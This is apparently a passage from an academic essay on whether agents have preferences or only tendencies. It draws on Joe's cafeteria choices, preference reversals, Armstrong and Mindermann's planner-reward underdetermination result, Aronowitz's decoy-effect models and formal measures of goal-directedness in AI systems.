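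This gives a sensible result for the mugs. Suppose a student would value the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. She takes the mug over $2 and $10 over the mug, whichever way we ask, so her preference survives the inconsistency at those amounts. Between $3.12 and $7.12, her answer depends on whether she is choosing or selling, so we can't say whether she prefers the mug or the money.

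Fumagalli adds that people often want to be consistent. In an experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, participants were willing to revise circular choices once they noticed them. That supports the view that people accept consistency as a standard. It doesn't show that the revised ranking existed beforehand, and Savage's revision shows how much the result may depend on the way someone revises.

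Bernheim concedes that people often combine the things they care about only when they have to choose, which is very close to what Slovic says about constructed preferences. He can accept this because he needs only the comparisons that stay the same however we ask the question. Elliott's theorem, by contrast, requires a complete ranking within its chosen set of outcomes and gambles, so a set that included both the mug and $5 wouldn't qualify.

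One could also try to show that Joe is consistent by describing his options in more detail. The economist Michael Bacharach observed that whether someone has broken a rule of rationality depends on which options the theorist treats as different. If "cake at the front" and "cake at the back" are different options, Joe may prefer cake at the front to an apple at the back, and an apple at the front to cake at the back, without contradiction. But if every difference counted, no behaviour would be inconsistent, because two choices always differ in some detail. We should therefore separate outcomes only by differences that matter to the agent. The position of the cake is part of the outcome if Joe enjoys cake more when he doesn't have to reach for it, but not if he has never thought about its position and tastes no difference.

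### Whether Joe makes a mistake

A choice is a mistake if it falls short of some standard, and for some choices the standard is obvious. In some countries, energy companies sell the same gas and electricity under different tariffs, and many customers pay more than they need to because the tariffs are complicated. Infante and colleagues accept that these customers are making a mistake, since anyone can rank the tariffs by price.

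A defender of preferences will answer that we can judge these customers' choices by price only because they would rather pay less. A river that takes a long route to the sea hasn't made a mistake, because it has no preference for getting there sooner. If people were like rivers, we could describe and predict their habits, but we would have no grounds for saying that they had chosen badly. On this view, anyone who accepts that people make mistakes must also accept that they have preferences.

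Those who think agents have only tendencies can instead use endorsement as the standard, meaning whether an agent accepts, on reflection, what it is disposed to do. Bob's two sentences were wrong by this standard, even though he had no settled ranking of punishments for them to violate. Joe's choice is likewise a mistake if he would reject it once he understood how he came to make it.

The two standards agree when Joe has a false belief. Suppose he takes the cake because someone accidentally put a "sugar-free" label next to it. A defender of preferences says he wanted to avoid sugar and was misinformed. Bernheim would also call this a mistake, because Joe's belief about the cake conflicts with information that was available to him, and he would have chosen differently without that error. A defender of tendencies says Joe will disown the choice when he finds out. But Joe will disown it because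 he wants to avoid sugar, so endorsement seems to depend on a preference here.

The case is different if Joe knows all about the cake and takes it only because it is at the front. We can tell him this and ask whether he is happy to let the layout of the counter decide his lunch. Suppose he says no, both in the cafeteria and at the mirror. He then rejects the way he chose, although he still can't say whether he should have had the fruit. By the standard of endorsement, he has made a mistake. If he has no ranking of the two foods, we can't reach that verdict by comparing his choice with what he ranks higher.

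A defender of preferences may say that Joe has revealed another preference, for choosing his lunch on its merits. Perhaps he has, but this preference is about how he chooses and not about an outcome, since he might end up with the same cake either way. So endorsement can supply a standard without relying on a preference over outcomes, at least in this case. If Joe says he doesn't mind, because he had to pick something and the front of the counter was as good a reason as any, he has made no mistake by either standard.

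Joe's willingness to pay can lose him money. Suppose he has the fruit, sees the cake at the front, and pays 10p to swap. The staff then move the fruit to the front, and he pays another 10p to swap back, which leaves him with the fruit he started with and 20p poorer. Neither swap went against a ranking of cake and fruit, but together they went against his preference for keeping his money, and he would presumably disown them when he added up the cost. Here the defender of preferences has the simpler explanation. Still, Joe could stop the loss without deciding which food he likes better. As Infante and colleagues note, someone who refuses every swap can never lose money this way, yet no single ranking of the options fits their behaviour, because they keep whatever they already have.

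Endorsement, like choice, can vary with the circumstances. If Joe endorses choosing the cake when he is hungry but rejects that choice when he looks in the mirror, the defender of tendencies has to decide which judgment counts, and is no better able to do so than Hausman was. It would help to find a judgment Joe makes in both situations, such as that the layout of the counter shouldn't matter, but there may not always be one.

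Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a similar test on real people. After their third experiment, they interviewed the eleven participants whose preferences had reversed and tried to persuade them to change their answers. When explaining the inconsistency wasn't enough, the interviewer described how to make money from it. Suppose someone prices the riskier bet at 600 points and the safer one at 380, but would rather play the safer one. The interviewer sells her the riskier bet for 600, lets her exchange it for the safer one, and buys that back for 380. She is left with no bet and 220 fewer points, and the interviewer can repeat the trades.

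Six people changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about the money. These nine are hard to interpret because the interviewer pressed harder the longer they held out, and some may have given way to be polite. The other two refused to change anything and said their original answers reflected their true feelings about the bets. They endorsed both answers even though they understood the conflict and what they could lose by it, so by the standard of endorsement they made no mistake. It is more plausible that they had no overall preference between those bets, though a defender of preferences could say that they were wrong about what they preferred.

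## Whether any evidence can separate the two descriptions

Both sides can explain why the two people kept their conflicting answers. If both sides can explain whatever an agent does, no experiment will settle the dispute.

### Every behaviour maximises something

The quickest way to give any agent a preference is to reward the behaviour itself. Let s be the situation Alexander's robot is in, a the act it performs, and π its program, so that π(s) is the act the program selects in that situation. Now define a reward:

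R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

The robot always gets the maximum reward. It fires at holograms because firing at them gives a reward of 1, and it lets people fit lenses to its camera because doing nothing then gives a reward of 1. A falling stone also maximises a reward of this kind. This is an extreme case of overfitting, and it makes the claim that an agent maximises some utility function empty unless we restrict the function.

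An obvious restriction is to let only outcomes count. Suppose the robot visits two rooms, and in each it can fire at the blue patch, fire at a grey box or drive on. In the first room the patch is solid. In the second it is a hologram, and the box is the projector. Suppose the robot knows what each act leads to and fires at the patch in both rooms. In the first room it gets rid of the blue, although firing at the box would have used the same charge and left the blue there. In the second it leaves the blue there, although firing at the box would have used the same charge and got rid of it. No ranking can put each of these outcomes above the other, so the restriction does exclude some behaviour.

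Requiring utility to depend only on outcomes excludes less than one might hope. A utility function that gives every outcome the same value still fits any behaviour, since every act is then as good as any other. We can rule that out by requiring the agent to prefer what it gets to what it turned down. But we could also describe the outcomes in more detail. Suppose the robot's shot through the hologram leaves the blue in place but slightly warms the wall behind it. If we count "blue remains, wall warm" as a separate outcome and rank it highest, the robot is again maximising utility. Nearly every act leaves some trace, so a sufficiently detailed list of outcomes lets us assign utility to acts through their traces.

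We could also drop the assumption that the robot knows what its acts lead to. If it takes the hologram for a solid object, a simple preference for less blue fits its behaviour in both rooms. So restricting preferences to outcomes is informative about an agent only after we have decided how finely to divide the outcomes and what the agent believes, and its behaviour doesn't determine either.

### A planner and a reward

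In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) extend the problem to agents that reason badly. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, which contains all of the agent's skill and biases. They assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing. The observer only has to work out which planner and which reward function produced the behaviour.

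Behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function, because the planner might ignore the reward. The robot's program fits at least these three pairs:

| Planner | Reward | Why the robot fires at a blue patch |
|---|---|---|
| Best: takes the act with the highest reward | R: 1 for following the program, 0 for anything else | Firing is worth 1, the most available |
| Worst: takes the act with the lowest reward | −R: −1 for following the program, 0 for anything else | Firing is worth −1, the least available |
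| Fixed: runs the program whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Firing is the next step of the program |

In symbols:

Best(R) = Worst(−R) = Fixed(0) = π

Reversing both signs also works on sensible explanations. Suppose Wei Dai's robot has three blue cells on its grid and predicts that a shot will leave two. It scores each blue cell as −1, so firing scores −2 and not firing scores −3. It takes the higher score and fires. A second machine scores each blue cell as +1 and always takes the act with the lowest score. Firing scores 2 and not firing scores 3, so it fires too. The two machines would do the same thing in every situation, although the first machine's scores suggest a preference for less blue and the second's suggest a preference for more.

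#### Why the simplest explanation may be empty

It is natural to reply that we should choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest way to write the robot's program takes 1,000 bits. Any pair that fits the robot gives us another way to write it, which is to run the planner on the reward. If that instruction takes 20 bits, no pair can be shorter than 980 bits, because otherwise we would have found a way to write the program in fewer than 1,000. Each pair in the table consists of the program and a short addition, such as an instruction to take the act with the highest reward. If the addition takes 50 bits, the pair takes 1,050, which is close to the minimum. (The figures are invented.)

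A sensible explanation of a human being is probably much longer. In one experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. A sensible planner would have to specify how large this effect is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full record of what people pay doesn't contain this information, because it doesn't mark which part of each price is the error. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture, but don't prove, that any sensible pair is more complex than the empty ones. Their argument for the reversed pairs is firmer, since two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program.

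These lengths depend on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but it would be odd to base a theory of preference on an unreasonable one. Penalising explanations that take a long time to compute doesn't solve the problem either.

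#### What an observer has to add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about what an agent is likely to want, or about what counts as reasoning well, that the observer can't learn just by watching. Lewis's principle of charity is one. Evans and his colleagues made another when they listed the faults a planner might have. This let them conclude that the person in the doughnut shop preferred the vegetarian café.

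People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and their judgements often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions, though not all. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied Allais's gambles in 1974, their participants disagreed about which answers were rational. Some changed their minds after hearing arguments for one side. People would likewise disagree about whether Savage's first answers or his corrected ones showed his real preferences.

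The same difficulty arises between goals and beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes an agent that chooses between two treatments, only one of which will work, depending on a hidden condition. Suppose a doctor knows that treatment A can work only if the condition is present and treatment B only if it is absent. We tell her how likely the condition is and find that she switches from B to A when its probability passes 0.6. Let a and b be the chances of a cure that she gives each treatment in the cases where it can work. If she cares only about curing the patient, then at the switching point

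0.6 × a = 0.4 × b

so b = 1.5a, and she thinks B is half as effective again as A. But suppose she thinks they are equally effective and considers a cure by B worth 1.5 times as much, because B is gentler. She would then switch at exactly the same point. If we know her goal we can work out her beliefs, and if we know her beliefs we can work out her goal. As Levine reports, nobody can recover both from behaviour alone without further assumptions.

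#### How much the result matters in practice

The perverse planner is the most alarming part of the result, but it may not be a real rival. Engineers can convert a program that maximises a reward into one that minimises a cost by changing a sign, and nobody thinks the second program wants high costs and always fails to get them. If wanting something means, at least roughly, being inclined to bring it about, then the machine that scores blue cells as +1 and picks the lowest score wants less blue, and its designer has just used an unusual notation. This reply relies on a normative assumption, but a very weak one that most people would accept as part of what "want" means.

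That assumption is much less helpful when an agent brings about one thing on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday. Suppose Joe takes the cake and later regrets it. Under one pair of planner and reward, taking the cake is his mistake, and under another, the regret is. Both pairs describe him as usually inclined to bring about what he wants. So the result is a weak objection to the claim that a healthy animal wants food, but a considerably stronger one when a bounded agent fails often and we have to decide which of its acts are the failures.

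Another reply is that real observers can use evidence other than behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She stays in and pays to see his cards. She may want to win the money and have judged from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to the same decision.

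If Alice were a computer program, we could look at how it works. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in if it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and stay in if it was below a half. This would settle the matter as long as the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represented her chance of winning, which is the kind of question philosophers disagreed about with the frog. A human brain has no such labels, so with a human Alice we would more likely show her Bob's cards and see what she did next. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but add that interpreting what we saw would rely on many normative assumptions.

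They don't see their result as a reason for despair. An observer who assumes perfect rationality will misread people, and one who assumes only simplicity will learn nothing about what people want, but there are many possible assumptions in between.

### One diner, two descriptions

Aronowitz argues in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* that even if we could see the whole mechanism and agreed about everything it did, we might still not be able to say which part was the preference.

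Her example is a restaurant that seems to offer only Xi'an noodles and eggplant. You slightly favour the eggplant. Then you notice that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which you have always found less tasty than the Xi'an kind, and you are drawn to the Xi'an noodles instead. Many experiments have found this decoy effect, in which adding an option that is similar to an existing one but worse makes people more likely to choose the existing one. It appears to break the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a rule by which someone who prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles on a short menu can't prefer the noodles on a longer one.

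In 2016 Andrew Howes and colleagues explained the effect without giving up the rule. In their model, the diner has a stable ranking of the dishes but only noisy estimates of how much she would like each one and how they compare. A worse dish gives her a hint about the value of the better one.

Suppose the diner rates the eggplant 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. She has so little idea how much she'd like the Xi'an noodles that she rates them 50. Then she sees the Lanzhou noodles and can tell she'd like them less than the Xi'an noodles. If each noodle dish was equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to her, the better of the two is worth about 67 on average. She now orders the Xi'an noodles instead of the eggplant, although what she values hasn't changed. On this account, which Aronowitz calls the structural model, she is doing as well as anyone could with such an unclear view of her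 own ranking.

Her rival model adapts an idea that the philosopher Thomas Icard proposed for probabilities, also in 2016. He illustrates it with a Galton box, a board of evenly spaced pegs with slots at the bottom. Balls dropped from the top bounce off the pegs and pile up in the shape of a bell curve. Each ball is a sample from that curve, but the curve isn't stored anywhere in the box. Icard suggested that a person's degrees of confidence might likewise be dispositions to produce samples, with no stored distribution behind them. In Aronowitz's dispositional model, the diner's preference is her disposition to come up with one comparison or another when she looks at a menu, and the stable ranking is only a mathematical summary of that disposition.

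The calculations and the diner's orders are the same in both models. Aronowitz has only moved the word "preference" from one part of the model to another, but this changes the ways the diner is rational.

| | Structural model | Dispositional model |
|---|---|---|
| What the preference is | The stable ranking | The disposition to sample |
| Whether the preference obeys the rule about irrelevant alternatives | Yes | No |
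| Whether the diner does the best she can with what she has access to | Yes | No |
| Whether her choices always reflect her preference | No | Yes |

An ideal agent would satisfy all three conditions. The dispositional diner fails the second because nothing inside her is inaccessible. An observer could in principle sample her answers endlessly, work out the underlying ranking and answer more consistently than she does.

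#### Three places to look for an answer

Aronowitz argues that decision theory can't settle which model to prefer, because its ideal agents have no inner workings. Dutch book arguments, for example, concern the bets an agent would accept, whatever goes on inside it. A theory built on such arguments can't settle whether a preference is a stored ranking or a disposition. It is also unclear which diner is closer to the ideal, since each is rational in a way the other isn't and there is no obvious way to weigh the two. Even if one were clearly closer, that would be a bad reason to choose its model, because the models are meant partly to help us find out how rational people are.

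Brain data seem more promising, but to interpret them we would first need a theory of what it takes for a brain to represent a preference. Aronowitz thinks that neither decision theory nor neuroscience can supply this theory by itself. If neuroscientists found a tidy ranking of outcomes stored in the brain, it would be unreasonable to explain someone's choices by a disposition instead. They are unlikely to find one, but the structural model doesn't require it. Decision theory defines a preference by what it does and doesn't specify how it is stored, so the ranking could be present in a form that looks nothing like a list.

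Since both models fit the data, the remaining way to choose between them is by qualities such as simplicity and depth of explanation. These qualities decide the matter in extreme cases. If someone's choices were wildly erratic, the disposition would be the better explanation, because the structural model would have to posit a neat ranking behind a barrier that hardly ever let it influence what the person did. If the choices were almost perfectly consistent, a plain ranking would explain them directly, while the dispositional model would need an enormous number of samples to reproduce them. Aronowitz places people between these extremes. They fall for decoys but usually choose fairly well, and psychologists disagree about how consistent they are.

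How errors change with longer thought is also evidence. Random noise averages out as someone takes more samples. If a diner who thought for longer settled on the same ranking whatever else was on the menu, it would be natural to say that she had been finding out what she liked. A bias that remained however long she thought would be harder to explain with the structural model, which would need an added mechanism to account for why she never got closer to her own ranking.

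Aronowitz's argument is persuasive about people like the diner, but it covers less of the dispute than it may seem to. Both of her mathematical models include a ranking of outcomes, and both diners would presumably stop ordering a dish that had made them ill. Alexander's robot has no such ranking to relabel, so Aronowitz's argument doesn't make it a matter of labelling whether the robot prefers anything. It does undermine the hope that, by examining a somewhat inconsistent agent who responds to outcomes closely enough, we could discover whether a true preference lay behind the inconsistency. She thinks progress will require new, partly normative standards for how efficient, coherent and quick to learn an imperfect agent should be.

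### Comparing how well a goal predicts

Several computer scientists have tried to treat the question as a matter of degree. They start from Dennett's intentional stance and try to calculate how much attributing a goal to a system helps predict its behavior.

#### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A device description lists what the system does in response to each input. An agent description gives the system a goal and predicts that it will mostly do what serves that goal. A stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since its rule and its goal take about equally long to state. AlphaGo's policy network plays the board game Go by responding to each position without searching ahead. A mechanical description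 of the network would be an immense list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So for Orseau and colleagues, even a purely reactive system can be a clear case of an agent.

If we consider the two kinds of description equally likely to begin with, Bayes' theorem gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agent descriptions, and D is its average over all the device descriptions.

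They apply this to a triangle moving around a grid that contains a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. The candidate goals are to reach each of the four balloons. A device chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is in the cell in front of it. Suppose the triangle makes ten moves to the right through empty cells, straight towards the red balloon, while the other balloons are behind it. The goal of reaching red has a weight of 1/4. Averaged over every possible rate of error, an agent with that goal makes ten correct moves in a row with probability 1/11. The other goals add almost nothing, so G is about 1/44. A device is in the same situation at each step, and its average over every possible habit gives ten moves to the right a probability of 1/286. Therefore

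P(agent | behaviour) = (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) ≈ 0.87

This number depends heavily on the list of goals. If we added 96 more targets, all behind the triangle, the goal of reaching red would have a weight of only 1/100. G would fall to about 1/1,100, and the probability of an agent to about 0.21, although the triangle had moved in the same way. If we removed the red balloon from the list, hardly any support for an agent would remain. The number also depends on the device descriptions. These give no advantage to simple habits such as going straight on, so a ball rolling to the right would score 0.87 too.

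Orseau and colleagues also describe an ideal version that considers every device a computer could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. This solves the problem with the ball, but some of those programs are themselves planners with goals, so the device description of an agent is never longer than the agent description by more than a fixed amount. Over a long enough run of behaviour, this amount may hardly matter, and the mechanical description can predict as well as the goal-based one. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for the time they take to run, which weakens this effect.

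#### A mouse and some cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than pure chance. They consider agents that pursue the goal with every possible degree of skill, and pick the one that predicts the behaviour best. If q is the probability that this agent would do what the real one did, and k is the number of acts available, the score for a single decision is

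average of ln q − ln(1/k)

where ln is the natural logarithm. In their example a mouse finds cheese to its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction comes from an imperfect cheese-seeker that also succeeds 80% of the time:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as far from chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give it a negative score instead, which would mean adopting the weak assumption that excludes perverse planners.

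Their measure avoids the trivial reward because the observer chooses what the goal may be about and can exclude the agent's own acts. If the acts are included, every agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. If the observer excludes what the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. The score also depends on which goals are considered. In one experiment, the agent headed perfectly for a target region on a small grid. Its score for that goal fell as the researchers enlarged the region, because reaching it became weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score stayed high when they used a neural network to search for the goal that best predicted what the agent did. The agent always went to the nearest part of the region, so a narrower goal fitted it better than the one it had been given.

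The formula can also be applied to Alexander's robot. Suppose 80% of the rooms contain a solid patch and 20% a hologram, and the robot has its usual three acts. The proposed goal is to get rid of the blue. If we treat the robot as able to tell the rooms apart, the best match is an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and divides its failures equally between the two other acts. That agent would fire at the patch with probability 0.8 when it was solid and 0.1 when it was a hologram:

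0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.1 − ln(1/3) ≈ 0.46

The maximum score is 1.10, which the ideal robot would reach if it could tell the rooms apart. But if we assume that Alexander's robot can't tell them apart, its score rises to 1.10, because a perfect pursuer of the goal with the same limit would also always fire at the patch. So the score depends on the limits we attribute to the robot as well as on the goal. It also depends on the mix of rooms, because with no holograms the robot would score 1.10 either way. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical agents can get very different scores if they spend their time in different places.

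#### Later measures

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid choosing a particular goal. They compare two ways of generating a policy, an agent's whole pattern of behaviour: picking a policy completely at random, or picking a reward at random and then finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy's score is the probability that the second method produces it divided by the probability that the first does. To estimate the score, they generated thousands of small worlds with ten states each and trained a classifier to guess which method had produced a policy. The most useful clue was how often the policy stayed in the same state, which makes sense because an agent with a favourite state will leave most of the others. But this approach only replaces the choice of a goal with a choice of how to draw goals at random, and they consider more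 than one way to do that.

They then trained a small language model on mathematics problems in two ways, correcting either every word-fragment it produced or just one at random. A classifier could tell the two models apart by their internal activity, even on a second set of problems. Xu and Rivera liken the sparser training to having a distant goal. That is a large step, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises it while arguing more broadly that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It argues that measures based on behaviour require a definition of goals and agents, and that measures based on internal activity require an account of what the internal states mean. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) uses mathematics to argue, similarly, that a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and it questions whether agents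 and non-agents can be told apart even in principle.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 measure of how far a language model pursues a goal, given what it is capable of. On this measure, goal-directedness was distinct from performance and carried over from one task to another. Rogers similarly doesn't count Shallow Green's losses as evidence against its wanting to win. The 2026 paper also lists the conditions under which experiments on behaviour could identify an agent's goal. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to design new situations, and the agent must pursue its goal perfectly and carry it into every new situation. A bounded agent doesn't meet these conditions because, by definition, it can't pursue its goal perfectly.

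The scores are still useful for comparing two agents once we have fixed the goals, the outcomes and the information. The ideal robot will outscore Alexander's whenever both can tell a hologram from a solid patch. But Alexander's robot and Wei Dai's behave identically in these rooms, so they get the same scores. To tell them apart by their behaviour, we would have to add something like the pot of yellow paint, which only the grid robot would use, and we would think of adding it only if we already suspected that one of them was making predictions.
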